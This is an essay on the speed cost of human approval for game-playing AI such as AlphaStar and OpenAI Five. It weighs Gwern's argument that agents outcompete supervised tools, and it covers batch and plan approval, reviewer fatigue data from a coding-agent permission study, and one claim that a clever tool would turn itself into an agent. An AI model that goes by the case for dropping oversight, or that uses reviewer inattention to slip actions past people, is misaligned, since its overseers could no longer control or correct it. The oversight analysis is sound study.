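# Real-time strategy game AI and the speed penalty of keeping humans in the loop

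## StarCraft II, Dota 2 and the question of human supervision

DeepMind, a laboratory in London, built the program AlphaStar to play StarCraft II, and OpenAI built OpenAI Five to play Dota 2. The programs beat professional players in 2018 and 2019. Both games are real-time strategy games in the broad sense that all players act at the same time, so an opponent can keep acting while a player thinks.

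The two programs come up in discussions of AI safety because they beat professionals without a person approving their actions. Requiring approval is one way to keep an AI system under control, but it takes time, which is a disadvantage in a fast contest. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the writer Gwern, argues that systems acting for themselves will outcompete systems whose actions humans must approve and carry out, and the two programs' wins seem to support this. Critics answer that AlphaStar won by giving commands faster and more accurately than any human can. Such wins may therefore show that human-supervised AI would lose, or only that machines can enter commands faster than people.

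### A match of StarCraft II

In the usual competitive format, two people play each other on one map. Each picks one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and buildings, and starts with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather two resources, minerals and vespene gas. The player spends these on more workers, new technology, an army of soldiers and vehicles, and the buildings that produce it. A player loses when all their buildings are destroyed or when they leave the game.

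Players see only the areas of the map near their own units. A "fog of war" covers the rest, so they have to send a unit to see what the opponent is building. The visible areas do not all fit on the screen, so players view one area in detail through a movable camera and the whole map in a small, coarse version. Moving the camera takes time they could have spent giving orders.

Estimates of match length vary with who is playing. DeepMind and Blizzard, the game's developer, opened the game to AI researchers with the paper *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017), which gives a range from a few minutes to an hour. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) puts professional matches at 20 to 30 minutes. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues), the main paper on AlphaStar, describes games of about ten minutes with thousands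 of actions in each. The game updates 22.4 times a second at the faster of its two standard speeds.

Speed helps because a player always has more to do than there is time for. The player must give orders to the base while the army is fighting, sometimes in two places. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, points out that combat is fine-grained enough for an outnumbered player to win a battle by controlling individual units better, for example by concentrating fire on the most vulnerable enemies. Simple programs have for years steered dozens of units separately in ways no human can, but that speed was not enough to win a whole match against a highly skilled player. Before AlphaStar, according to Vinyals and colleagues, the most successful StarCraft programs executed tens of thousands of actions a minute or saw the whole map at once, yet no StarCraft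 program had beaten even high-level casual players.

Players divide the work into micro, the control of individual units in combat, and macro, the running of the economy, production and the overall plan. *Macro action selection with deep reinforcement learning in StarCraft* (2018), a study of the original StarCraft, counts 250 to 400 macro actions in a typical game of around 20 minutes, or one every three to five seconds. A human supervisor could conceivably approve or reject each action at that rate, but nobody could do so for micro, where a professional may issue several commands a second.

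### A match of Dota 2

Dota 2 is played between two teams of five. Players usually class it as a multiplayer online battle arena, a genre that grew out of real-time strategy. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021), the paper on OpenAI Five, calls it a real-time strategy game in the introduction but contrasts it with "RTS games like Starcraft" in a footnote. A StarCraft player commands an economy and an army of up to hundreds of units, while a Dota player controls a single hero, a character with its own special abilities.

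In Dota 2, two teams defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each base contains a structure called the ancient, and a team loses when its ancient is destroyed. Weak soldiers called creeps, which no player controls, walk towards the enemy base and attack whatever they meet. The players' heroes collect gold from creeps, buy items with it and improve their abilities, so a team that does well early tends to have stronger heroes later. Each team sees only the ground near its own units and buildings and has to guess at the rest. A match takes about 45 minutes.

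A Dota 2 player usually controls one hero and so gives fewer orders than a StarCraft II player. Speed matters more for reacting in time. If an enemy emerges from the fog and attacks, the player has only a moment to retreat or strike back. But the five players on a team also have to agree on whom to attack, when to withdraw and who gets the gold, and speed helps little with those decisions.

### How to measure speed

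A StarCraft player's speed is usually measured in actions per minute (APM), which counts every command, including repeated and useless ones. Vinyals and colleagues reported in 2017 that humans typically make between 30 and 300 actions per minute, rising roughly with skill, and that professionals often spike above 500. Korzekwa describes a ten-second burst at 600 APM by Serral, one of the best players in the world, in which many of the commands were the same order repeated, something a player can do by holding down a key.

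Effective actions per minute (EPM), the game's own measure, is a fairer count because it excludes commands classified as having no effect. But it still counts a rough click and an exact one equally. A human has to aim a mouse, whereas AlphaStar sent coordinates and unit identifiers directly to the game, so it could not press the wrong key by accident. Two players with the same EPM may therefore differ considerably in what they can do.

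Reaction time is the delay between an event becoming visible and the player's first response to it. Berner and colleagues treat it as the key measure of dexterity in Dota 2, but they think actions per minute (APM) matters more in StarCraft because players have so many units to command. They put typical human visual reaction time at about 250 milliseconds and add that reliable figures for Dota professionals are hard to find.

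A mechanical advantage is an edge that comes from speed, precision or a wider view of the map rather than from better choices. The two are not fully separate, because faster execution can make better plans possible. For example, a player who can control two battles at once may sensibly choose to start two.

### How the programs learned and what they achieved

Each program chooses its actions using a policy, a trained function that takes the history of observations and returns a probability for each available action. The program then draws one action from that distribution. OpenAI Five did this on every fourth frame of a game running at 30 frames a second, which is once every 0.133 seconds, or about 20,000 times in a match. Five copies of the same policy controlled the five heroes.

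AlphaStar first trained by imitation learning, in which a policy learns to predict a human player's next action in a recorded game. Vinyals and colleagues used 971,000 recordings from the top 22% of players. Imitation alone produced a program that outranked 84% of humans. The rest of AlphaStar's skill came from reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy towards actions that lead to reward.

OpenAI Five learned through self-play, in which a program plays against itself. It played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. In StarCraft, self-play can cycle through the same strategies without making progress, because strategy A may beat B and B may beat C, while C beats A. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaStar in a "league" of many versions, some of which were trained only to find weaknesses in the main ones.

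The gap between two players' ratings in Elo or MMR (match-making rating, Blizzard's scale for StarCraft II) predicts how often each will win. The AlphaStar paper gives the probability that a player rated *r* beats a player rated *s* as approximately Φ((*r* − *s*)/568), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A player with a 100-point lead therefore wins about 57% of games, and a player with a 568-point lead wins about 84%.

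AlphaStar won test matches against two StarCraft II professionals in December 2018. In 2019 it reached Grandmaster level with all three races on Blizzard's public server, placing above 99.8% of ranked human players. OpenAI Five played a version of Dota 2 limited to 17 of the game's 117 heroes. It beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, 2–0 in April 2019 and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public.

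### Tools, agents and the person in the loop

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave an influential statement of the hope that people could benefit from a very capable AI without letting it act. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) criticised the institute, which was concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. In Karnofsky's account, both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a set of data D. A tool then displays the answer, along with the likely consequences of A and of other actions that score well, while an agent executes A. Google Maps is a tool because it proposes a route and leaves the driving to the user. Watson, the quiz-playing program, ran as an agent when it answered questions on *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead have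 shown a person its best candidate answers with their scores.

Karnofsky held that any program in which the calculation is a separate step can run as a tool or as an agent, and that this covers most or all modern software. It seems to cover AlphaStar. Its policy outputs an action, which passes through software that limits the action rate before reaching the game. Engineers could in principle have shown the action to a person at that point. AlphaStar's success is therefore no evidence that a StarCraft tool is impossible to build, but how well a player would do with one is an open question.

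Karnofsky's tool takes its data set, D, as fixed, but the state of a StarCraft match changes 22 times a second while the person reads the recommendation. Much of the data also comes only from actions such as moving the camera or sending out a scout. Karnofsky answered a general form of this worry by saying that a tool can recommend collecting more data, and that people can let it skip the review of such steps once experience shows them to be safe. That would help in a game too, though each skipped review makes the tool slightly more like an agent. To the objection that people will build agents anyway to outrun their rivals, Karnofsky replied that this calls for security measures to stop them. That reply covers what to do if agents have a competitive edge, but not how large the edge is.

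Two common arrangements lie between the pure tool and the pure agent. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action, or each batch of actions, before the system carries it out. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or redirect it. At OpenAI Five's pace, only batch approval makes sense, because the system makes a decision every 0.133 seconds and a person needs a quarter of a second to react. The middle ground is broad and includes Eric Drexler's proposal for AI services, in which fast components work under slow human direction.

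The speed penalty is the competitive strength a system loses by waiting for a human. One could express it in rating points, as the gap between a program that acts freely and the same program made to wait.

### Two senses of "autonomous"

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five were autonomous in that they acted without anyone's approval during a match. They were not autonomous in the sense that matters in most scenarios of AI escaping human control, because they did not pursue open-ended goals of their own.

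Developers set the rewards for both programs. AlphaStar received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with additional rewards in training for following strategies sampled from human games and a penalty for straying from the policy learned by imitation. OpenAI's team used its knowledge of Dota to write a reward function by hand, giving credit for winning and for things like collecting resources. The team also wrote fixed rules that decided which items OpenAI Five's heroes bought. Both programs could act only by issuing commands in a game.

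People set the goals of the StarCraft II and Dota 2 programs but let the programs choose their own moves. The programs' victories are at most evidence about how much worse they would have played if people had kept control of the moves. The victories are not evidence that a system with its own goals would play better than one whose goals people had set.

### What the argument needs

Concluding from these victories that supervised AI will lose requires several claims that are easy to confuse with one another. The most basic is that waiting for a human makes an AI weaker. Few people would deny this for StarCraft micro, but the effect may be small where a person approves only a plan or a handful of macro decisions.

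Unless AlphaStar and OpenAI Five won for reasons other than mechanical advantage, their wins are not evidence about contests in which fast clicking does not count. In *AlphaStar* (2019), the announcement of the first victories, DeepMind credited superior macro and micro decisions, and not click rate, reaction time or the program's view of the map. Korzekwa thought that AlphaStar had probably won through speed, but that the question was harder to settle than many of DeepMind's critics allowed. Researchers can help answer it with an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one part of a system to measure what that part contributes.

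If AlphaStar won mainly because it was fast, as critics argue, pausing for human approval is even more damaging in StarCraft, so the criticism gives only limited support to the case for approval. If AlphaStar won mainly because it made better choices, a human player might learn some of them from a tool and lose less from the delay. The criticism does make it harder to apply conclusions from StarCraft to slower contests, where there may be time to ask for approval.

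Finally, the argument about supervision concerns humans working with AI, which the matches that made the two programs famous did not test. In those matches, a program alone played professionals who had a mouse, a keyboard and no AI to advise them.

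## Why approving every action is slow

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is a reply to Karnofsky's claim that advanced AI would by default take the form of a tool. Its main economic argument is about speed and runs roughly as follows:

1. The slowest step in a process limits how fast the whole process can go.
2. As an AI improves, the person reviewing its output becomes the slowest step.
3. Anyone who drops the reviewer gains on rivals who keep one.
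4. Competition therefore favours AI that acts for itself.

Gwern accepts that the reviewer's replacement may be worse than a person in many respects, but it may still be preferred because it is cheaper or faster. Gwern also accepts that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. Reviewers may also lose their skills over time, as drivers do when they follow GPS directions, until they introduce more errors than they correct. Gwern thinks this happened in computer-assisted chess between humans.

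The essay also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that chooses which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and which experiments to run should learn more than one given a fixed data set. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict human moves and became superhuman only after playing against itself. This benefit comes mostly during training, so developers can let a program act freely in practice games, as they did with AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, and still require approval when it plays for real. *Tools want to become agents* argues instead that a clever tool's best plan for almost any goal would be to turn the tool into an agent.

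### Amdahl's law

The claim about the slowest step comes from Amdahl's law, a formula in computer architecture. Suppose one part of a task takes up a share *p* of the total time, and engineers make that part *s* times faster. The whole task then speeds up by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

However large *s* becomes, S stays below 1/(1 − *p*), because the rest of the task takes as long as before.

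Gwern applies this to a high-frequency trading algorithm whose human overseer takes up half of each decision's time, so the machine's share is *p* = 0.5. Making the machine ten times faster speeds up decisions 1.8 times, and an infinitely fast machine would only double their speed.

The gain from removing the overseer, by contrast, grows as the machine gets faster. At first, the machine and the overseer each take half of the decision time, so removing the overseer makes decisions twice as fast. Once the machine is ten times faster, a decision takes 0.55 of the original time, of which the overseer still takes 0.5. Removing the overseer then makes decisions eleven times faster.

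This arithmetic holds if the machine and the person work one after the other. It does not show whether the faster firm makes more money.

### Approving one action or a hundred

Suppose a program playing a real-time strategy game needs 0.227 seconds per action. That is 264 actions a minute, the cap DeepMind placed on AlphaStar in 2019. Suppose also that a person has to approve its actions and that each review takes one second. A real review would probably take longer, since a person needs a quarter of a second just to react to something on a screen.

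If the program waits for approval every time, each action takes 1.227 seconds and the rate drops to about 49 a minute. More generally, if the machine needs *m* seconds per action, a review takes *h* seconds and there is one review for every *k* actions, then

time per action = *m* + *h*/*k*

| Actions per review (*k*) | Seconds per action | Actions per minute | Speed-up from removing the reviewer |
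|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.227 | 49 | 5.4 times |
| 10 | 0.327 | 183 | 1.44 times |
| 100 | 0.237 | 253 | 1.04 times |
| No review | 0.227 | 264 | – |

Most of the slowdown disappears once each review covers ten actions, but the table assumes the machine's speed is fixed. If the machine became ten times faster, a review every hundred actions would slow it by the same proportion as a review every ten actions does now. To keep that proportion constant as machines get faster, people would have to review a smaller and smaller fraction of what they do.

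The formula also assumes that a review takes one second however many actions it covers, which is implausible if the person reads them all. If a review instead takes 0.8 seconds plus 0.2 seconds per command, even very large batches would not get the program above about 140 actions a minute. Liang (2026) models AI-assisted work similarly in *The Novelty Bottleneck*. In that model, checking and correcting grow with the size of the task, and decisions that need human judgement form a serial part that a faster machine cannot shorten. Batching therefore helps only if the reviewer can judge something much shorter than the full list of commands.

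### Rate and delay

A reviewer reduces the number of actions per minute and also delays each one. These effects are separate. For example, someone playing over a slow internet connection can give as many orders as usual, but each one arrives late.

Delay is harmful because the game keeps changing. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores an action against the state of the world when the action takes effect, rather than when the system chose it. Even if the program proposes a good strike on a group of enemy units and the reviewer is right to approve it, the units may have left a second later.

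In *At Human Speed*, Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018) tested delay separately from rate. They queued their programs' actions so that each reached the game a fixed number of steps late. On six Atari games, with delays of up to a third of a second, scores generally fell as the delay grew, though results for Ms. Pacman were mixed. Performance also dropped sharply in the fighting game *Super Smash Bros. Melee*. A character there can be in any of over three hundred animation states, such as jumping or being stunned, and a delayed program must choose each action before it is clear which state its character will be in when the action arrives.

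Firoiu and colleagues trained a model to predict the game state in which each action would take effect, and had the program choose its action for that state. With a delay of about 200 milliseconds, a program without prediction lost all six of its games against Professor Pro, the top player in the UK. A program with prediction did better, winning three of eight games after less than half as much training. Both programs acted 1,800 times a minute, several times faster than any professional, but neither won more games than it lost. This is a small number of games against one person, but it suggests that a high action rate cannot fully make up for a delay as long as a human's reaction time.

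A supervised program could do the same, proposing actions for the position it expects one second later. But it would have to predict five times as far ahead, and the reviewer would have to approve an action for a situation that had not happened yet.

Delay can also make some responses impossible. In the fighting game used by *FootsiesGym* (2026), a test environment for AI, each attack takes a certain number of frames to start, and the defender can block on reaction only within that time. If the delay is longer than that, the defender has to guess.

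Approving commands in batches improves the rate but can make the delay much worse. If the program has to choose a hundred commands before the review, it issues the last of them almost 24 seconds after it saw the position they were meant for. In a battle, most of those commands would be useless. If the reviewer instead checked only one command in a hundred, the others would go through without delay, but nobody would have approved them.

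### Does review have to be serial?

The program could keep proposing actions while people review earlier ones. Five reviewers who each take one second per action could together handle 300 a minute, more than the program produces, so the action rate would not fall. But every action would still be a second late, and each reviewer would have to judge an action without knowing whether the others would approve the ones before it. Extra reviewers help much more when the work splits into independent pieces.

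Another option is to require approval for only some actions. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of AI trading systems, describes designs in which a fast component handles routine decisions and passes hard ones to a slower component. Both components are machines, but a person could take the slower role. A StarCraft program could then keep building workers while it waited for permission to attack. But the program would have to recognise which decisions are important.

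One person can also supervise several machines. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define a robot's neglect time (NT) as how long it stays effective without attention, and its interaction effort (IE) as roughly how long a person takes to instruct it. The number of robots one person can run, which they call fan-out, is (IE + NT)/IE. In the game example, the interaction effort is the one-second review and the neglect time is how long the program takes to perform *k* actions. Someone approving every action could supervise only one program, but someone reviewing every hundredth action could in theory supervise about 23.

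In practice the number is probably lower. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, found that older formulas of this kind overestimate fan-out, which also depends on how long the operator believes a robot can work unattended. High fan-out lowers the cost of supervision per machine, which weakens the economic case for removing people, but it doesn't speed up any single match.

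### Does the opponent have to be fast?

A delay hurts a player only if an opponent can take advantage of it. In *The Effect of Latency on User Performance in Warcraft III* (2003), Sheldon, Girard and colleagues added network delay while people played the real-time strategy game, and found that it had a negligible effect on who won. Claypool extended the experiments to *Age of Mythology* and *Command and Conquer: Generals* in *The Effect of Latency on User Performance in Real-Time Strategy Games*, and found similar results.

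A one-second delay did surprisingly little harm in *Warcraft III*. Delays of up to 3.5 seconds added at most 14 seconds to a building task that took about eight minutes. In combat between equal armies, a one-second delay made the slower player lose about one extra unit. Players sent commands at roughly the same rate at every delay, so these differences mostly reflect the delay itself.

This is partly because many orders in these games stay valid for a while. An order to attack a particular unit still works after the target has moved. Delay had its clearest effect when players steered a unit along a winding path from one point to the next, where every 100 milliseconds of delay added about six seconds. Players who controlled their units individually in combat were also more sensitive to delay. When it exceeded half a second, players of the two later games tended to keep their army in one or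 two groups and stopped trying to outflank the enemy.

Both sides in these experiments were human, and the combat tests were small battles rather than full matches. A program that could exploit every one-second gap might well have made the delay a disadvantage. Still, given these results, it is hard to argue that delay decides real-time strategy games in general.

A program with one review for every ten actions makes 183 actions a minute, which is an ordinary rate for a human player, so it would have a chance against people. It would be at a much greater disadvantage against an unsupervised copy of itself. This second case matters for Gwern's argument, which concerns rivals who have access to similar AI and can choose whether to keep the reviewer. If a law or an agreement required all of them to keep the reviewer, reviews would still take time but would not put any of them behind.

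Greater speed can also stop being useful beyond a certain point. Kang and colleagues had language models play *Street Fighter*, in which a character can perform about five actions a second. A model that already responds in less than 200 milliseconds therefore gains nothing from being faster.

### Can the reviewer make up for the lost time?

A slower decision may be worth the wait if it is better. Kang and colleagues compared models of several sizes from one family. The larger models generally make better decisions but take longer. In *Street Fighter*, a fairly small model that responded in 195 milliseconds did best, beating a larger one that took 354 milliseconds. The smallest and fastest model did badly because its decisions were too poor.

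In a trading simulation, the largest model did best, earning 17% in a day at 1.3 seconds per decision and 27% at 0.7 seconds. A model half its size lost money at every speed in the published results, and lost more when it ran faster. The simulation covered two stocks on a single day, so the exact returns mean little, but it shows that a slow decision-maker can beat a fast one even where the exchange gives better prices to whoever responds first.

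A human reviewer has to improve the program's decisions enough to make up for the delay. In the game example, the program loses about 4.4 actions during each second of review, so approving single actions would be worthwhile only if the reviewer caught very frequent or very damaging mistakes.

Some evidence on how often reviewers intervene comes from programming rather than games. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users rejected 3% of the company's coding agent's requests for permission to run a command, but 39% of the whole plans it presented.

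Rejecting only 3% may have been largely correct, since most commands are harmless. So Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which it replaced one permission request with a request to run an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers stopped it. The figure was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) likewise warns that review gets worse when requests are too frequent or rushed. Reviewing every action therefore takes time and also makes reviewers less attentive.

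Anthropic was justifying a decision to stop asking for approval, and the testers might have been more careful with their own projects. A user may also reject a plan as a matter of taste. But the gap between 3% and 39% is large, and it makes sense that people have more to contribute to a plan than to a single command.

Applying these borrowed rates to the game gives a rough estimate of how many actions the program loses to review. If the reviewer rejects 3% of single actions, the program loses about 147 actions for each one the reviewer stops, and hardly any misplaced click does that much harm. If reviewing a plan takes thirty seconds, the program does nothing in the meantime, and the reviewer rejects 39% of plans, it loses about 340 actions for each rejected plan. That is more, but calling off a doomed attack may save the match.

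The same announcement is also a fair example of the pressure Gwern describes. Among business customers, users of the new mode produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code), though they may have been more productive anyway. Anthropic replaced the user's approval with an automated classifier that reviews each action. The classifier stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and if it blocks three actions in a row, the system goes back to asking the user. A firm that drops human approval of single actions may therefore still review each one with a faster, automated check.

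### Approving plans

Gwern's argument is strong against approving single actions in a fast game, because the program loses four fifths of its action rate, every action is late, and the reviewer is unlikely to catch much. The argument is far weaker against approving plans. A reviewer can read "Hold this position until the tanks are ready, then attack from the east" in a few seconds, and that plan may cover several minutes of play. The program still chooses each command as the situation changes, so the commands are not delayed.

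*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system like this for web and coding tasks. The system writes a plan in plain language, which the user can edit and must accept before anything happens. After that, it asks for approval only of high-stakes actions, such as a payment. Mozannar and colleagues describe this as moving the burden of interaction to the start. In a game, that can be before the match, so a player and a program could agree on an opening and the conditions for changing it without using any playing time.

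Changes during the match are harder. Suppose a person spends thirty seconds reviewing a new plan every five minutes. If the program stopped for each review, it would still average 240 actions a minute, but a thirty-second halt in the middle of a battle would probably lose it the game. It therefore has to continue with the old plan until the person decides. The delay then affects only changes of plan, and does harm mainly when the old plan has suddenly become bad.

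Some users seem to adopt a similar arrangement on their own, moving from being in the loop to being on it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes a study in which experienced users stopped approving each step but interrupted the agent more often during complex tasks.

Plan approval also gives the person less control. Someone who approves an attack has not approved how the program carries it out, and a reasonable plan can include a harmful action. Competitive pressure also remains, since a rival could gain a little by approving longer or vaguer plans, and a faster machine does more between approvals.

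## Action rate and map view in the first AlphaStar matches

DeepMind held AlphaStar's first matches against professionals in secret. On 12 December 2018 the program won five games in a row against Dario "TLO" Wünsch, and a week later it did the same against his teammate, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. DeepMind announced the results in a live broadcast on 24 January 2019, during which MaNa played one more game, against a new version of the program, and won.

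Every game was Protoss against Protoss on the same map. TLO normally plays Zerg. He had reached Grandmaster level with Protoss but was not playing at his professional standard. MaNa specialises in Protoss, and DeepMind counted him among the ten strongest Protoss players. The five wins over MaNa are therefore stronger evidence of the program's skill. If he and the program had been equally good, the program would have won all five games only about 3% of the time.

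The match format did help AlphaStar, though. Korzekwa notes that the two players faced eleven different agents from its training league, each with an incentive to build its own set of units. Neither player could find a weakness in one game and exploit it in the next. MaNa said afterwards that he had played too defensively because he did not know what to expect.

### What DeepMind claimed about speed

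DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. It took an average of 350 milliseconds to act on an observation, longer than the 250 milliseconds a person typically needs. By these figures the program was slower than both opponents, so DeepMind attributed the wins to better decisions.

TLO's figure was misleading because he used rapid-fire keys, which send the same command many times. DeepMind explained this in a clarification five days after the broadcast. It also conceded that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's, but did not change its conclusion about decision-making.

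Bursts were possible because of the way DeepMind had limited the program's speed. The machine-learning researcher Irpan (2019) lists the limits, which DeepMind set after consulting professionals. Each applied to the average rate over a certain period:

| Period | Highest average rate | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 APM | 50 |
| 15 seconds | 400 APM | 100 |
| 60 seconds | 300 APM | 300 |

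A program could obey all of these limits and still make 50 actions in one second, a rate of 3,000 APM, as long as it did nothing for the next four seconds. It could also do very little for most of a minute and save its actions for a battle.

The average reaction time hides variation in the same way. David Silver, one of the project's leaders, explained that the program chose how long to wait before looking at the game again. That wait averaged 250 milliseconds, and computing and sending the action took about another 100. When the program chose a short wait, it could react much faster than average.

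### Korzekwa's replay analysis

StarCraft II saves each match as a list of both players' commands, so once DeepMind released the replays, anyone could check its account. For game two against MaNa, Korzekwa calculated each player's average rate over five-second periods. AlphaStar averaged 180 APM over the whole game and MaNa averaged 270. In their busiest five-second periods, AlphaStar reached 495 APM and MaNa reached 615.

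MaNa was faster on both measures, but he and AlphaStar were doing very different things at their peaks. His peak came early in the game, when he switched rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving either a new order. He may have been warming up his fingers. Korzekwa tried something similar against the game's built-in opponent, adding many useless commands but not trying to keep them up during combat. This raised Korzekwa's rate from 50 APM to 130, and the match went about as well as one without the extra commands.

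AlphaStar's action rate peaked during the battle that probably won it the game. It moved its army into MaNa's base while avoiding exposed positions, concentrated its fire on the most vulnerable units and used a special ability to lift others off the ground so that they could not fight. Once most of MaNa's army was dead, it attacked his workers. It also kept sending a few production orders to its own base.

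A fair comparison therefore needs the human action rate in combat. To find it, Korzekwa asked StarCraft players on Reddit which professionals were exceptionally fast, then collected 51 tournament replays featuring at least one of them and analysed 15. Some of the others were too old to open, and some repeated players, race match-ups or maps already covered. For each player, Korzekwa recorded the three highest five-second peaks in action rate, noted whether the player was mainly fighting at the time, and added two to four further periods of combat.

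The professionals often reached 550 to 600 actions per minute (APM) outside combat, but usually peaked between 200 and 350 during combat. A few combat peaks were higher, but these tended to include repeated clicks or orders to the player's base.

| Five-second peak in combat | APM | Commands in five seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest for a winning professional | 215 | 18 |
| Usual range for professionals | 200–350 | 17–29 |
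| Level that no professional clearly exceeded | 400–450 | 33–38 |
| AlphaStar's lowest in a win over MaNa | just under 500 | about 41 |

Korzekwa found fourteen cases in which AlphaStar averaged over 400 actions per minute (APM) for five seconds of combat, and six in which it kept up more than 500 APM for longer than five seconds. None of these actions were the useless repeats that inflate human APM, and none were misclicks.

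Korzekwa lists several possible sources of error. The Reddit users and friends who suggested players may have overlooked someone. Korzekwa, who was not an expert on the game, judged by eye whether a player was mainly fighting. The software sometimes recorded events a few seconds too early or too late, a large error when each period lasts only five seconds. The length of the periods was somewhat arbitrary. The software also left out certain actions, including camera movements, by rules that Korzekwa had not checked in detail.

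These problems could shift the human range considerably, but they would have to be severe to close the gap. Some of the likely errors make humans look faster than they are, since Korzekwa looked for fast players and could not fully separate their combat orders from the rest. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the match against MaNa. This conclusion is well supported, but it is weaker than the claim that speed decided the match.

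### Pietikäinen's critique

Aleksi Pietikäinen was harsher in an essay that Boing Boing summarised and quoted, arguing that AlphaStar had played with superhuman speed and precision, and that DeepMind had claimed to prevent this, had failed, and most likely knew it. According to the essay, AlphaStar reached over 1,000 APM for five seconds at a time, and over 1,500 for fractions of a second.

These figures are two or three times as high as Korzekwa's, partly because some of them cover shorter periods. A player who averages 500 APM over five seconds gives about 42 commands. If 25 of those fall within one second, the rate for that second is 1,500 APM.

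The rest of the difference probably comes from how the game counts actions. StarCraft II's own counter scores an order with a target, such as an attack or a move, as two actions, and an order without one, such as "stop", as one. Forty-two attack orders in five seconds register as about 1,000 APM. DeepMind's limits used a different count, so a program that stayed within 600 APM under those limits could reach 1,200 on the game's counter. If Korzekwa's software counted each order once, both sets of figures could be correct. That would also help explain why DeepMind's averages for AlphaStar and MaNa are so much higher than Korzekwa's for game two, although the ratio between the players is about the same.

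Korzekwa's figures are better for comparing AlphaStar with people because they use the same counting method and the same five-second period for both. Pietikäinen's figures better show AlphaStar's top speed.

Pietikäinen also guessed at the cause of the bursts. If AlphaStar learned to make useless clicks from the human games it first trained on, a strict limit would have left it few actions for anything else. DeepMind would then have had to loosen the limit before the program could learn to fight properly, and the program could have used the extra actions for bursts that no human can match.

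Some of this fits what the developers said. Oriol Vinyals, another of the project's leaders, confirmed that agents often repeated "move" orders needlessly, and that early agents with very low limits did not learn micro at all. But he also said DeepMind had based the limits on human statistics, which is a simpler explanation of why they were so generous. Professionals do reach 600 APM, but not by giving 50 precise combat orders.

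Copied habits may explain why the limits were loose early in training, but not why DeepMind kept them loose for the matches. Mostly useless clicks would have given AlphaStar little advantage, but Korzekwa found that the clicking in its fastest bursts was useful. If so, the program had learned not to waste its actions when it mattered, and DeepMind could have tightened the limits again.

Irpan thought that everything DeepMind had told viewers was true. But the talk of human limits had led them to expect a program that would do only what a human could, and they were angry when it did more. Irpan suspected that they would have minded less if AlphaStar had used thousands of APM throughout and DeepMind had never compared it to a person.

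### Fast programs that lost

A high action rate had not been enough for earlier StarCraft programs to beat professionals. In 2017 the South Korean professional Song Byung-gu beat four of them in a total of 27 minutes, according to the BBC's *Human trounces AI bots at StarCraft video game*. One of the programs made 19,000 actions a minute, more than thirty times the rate of a top player. Song called some of the programs' reactions "stunning" but thought they had lost by being too cautious.

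Irpan concludes from programs like these that a high action rate is useless without a strategy. Before AlphaStar, nobody knew whether a program could beat a professional even with no limit on its speed, so AlphaStar must have had something the older programs lacked.

That is a good argument that AlphaStar did not win by speed alone, but it does not show that AlphaStar could have won without the speed. The older programs were very fast but had poor strategies, while AlphaStar had a much better strategy and was also fast in bursts. To find out what the bursts contributed, DeepMind would have had to slow AlphaStar down and change nothing else. The version it entered on the public server later in 2019 had stricter limits, but it also differed in other ways.

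Irpan also argues that micro takes judgment as well as clicking. In a battle, a player must decide many times a minute whether to advance or retreat, based on which units are nearby, who has the better position and where the rest of the enemy army might be. MaNa could reach 615 APM when he had nothing to decide, so his hand speed was probably not the only thing limiting him in battle. AlphaStar may have been faster partly because it took less time to decide.

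Aiming a mouse also takes time, so this cannot account for the whole difference. For human supervision, however, it hardly matters whether a program's advantage comes from deciding quickly or clicking quickly, because requiring a person to approve each order would remove both advantages.

### Seeing the whole map

AlphaStar also had a wider view than its opponents in the ten secret games. It observed everything its own units could see at once, as if the camera had zoomed out to show the entire map, while the fog of war hid the rest. It received this information as a list of units and their properties, such as position and damage, and did not have to select a unit to read them.

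The wide view also saved actions. Vinyals said that a game took AlphaStar about 1,000 actions without camera movements and would have taken two to three times as many with them. Neither the game's APM counter nor Korzekwa's software includes camera movements, so comparisons of APM leave out the ones MaNa had to make and AlphaStar did not.

DeepMind played down the advantage by pointing out that AlphaStar switched between areas of the map about 30 times a minute, much like the two professionals. But switching didn't slow AlphaStar down, and it could give orders in one place without losing sight of another. Korzekwa thinks this made it easier to control units across the map, which AlphaStar did very effectively against MaNa.

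The list of units also made it harder to surprise the program. In one game MaNa built Dark Templar, soldiers that are invisible apart from a faint shimmer. A busy human can miss the shimmer, but AlphaStar received the position of each hidden unit as data. According to Irpan, the program began building Observers, which reveal invisible units, as soon as the Dark Templar came within its range. It still could not target the Dark Templar until it had Observers.

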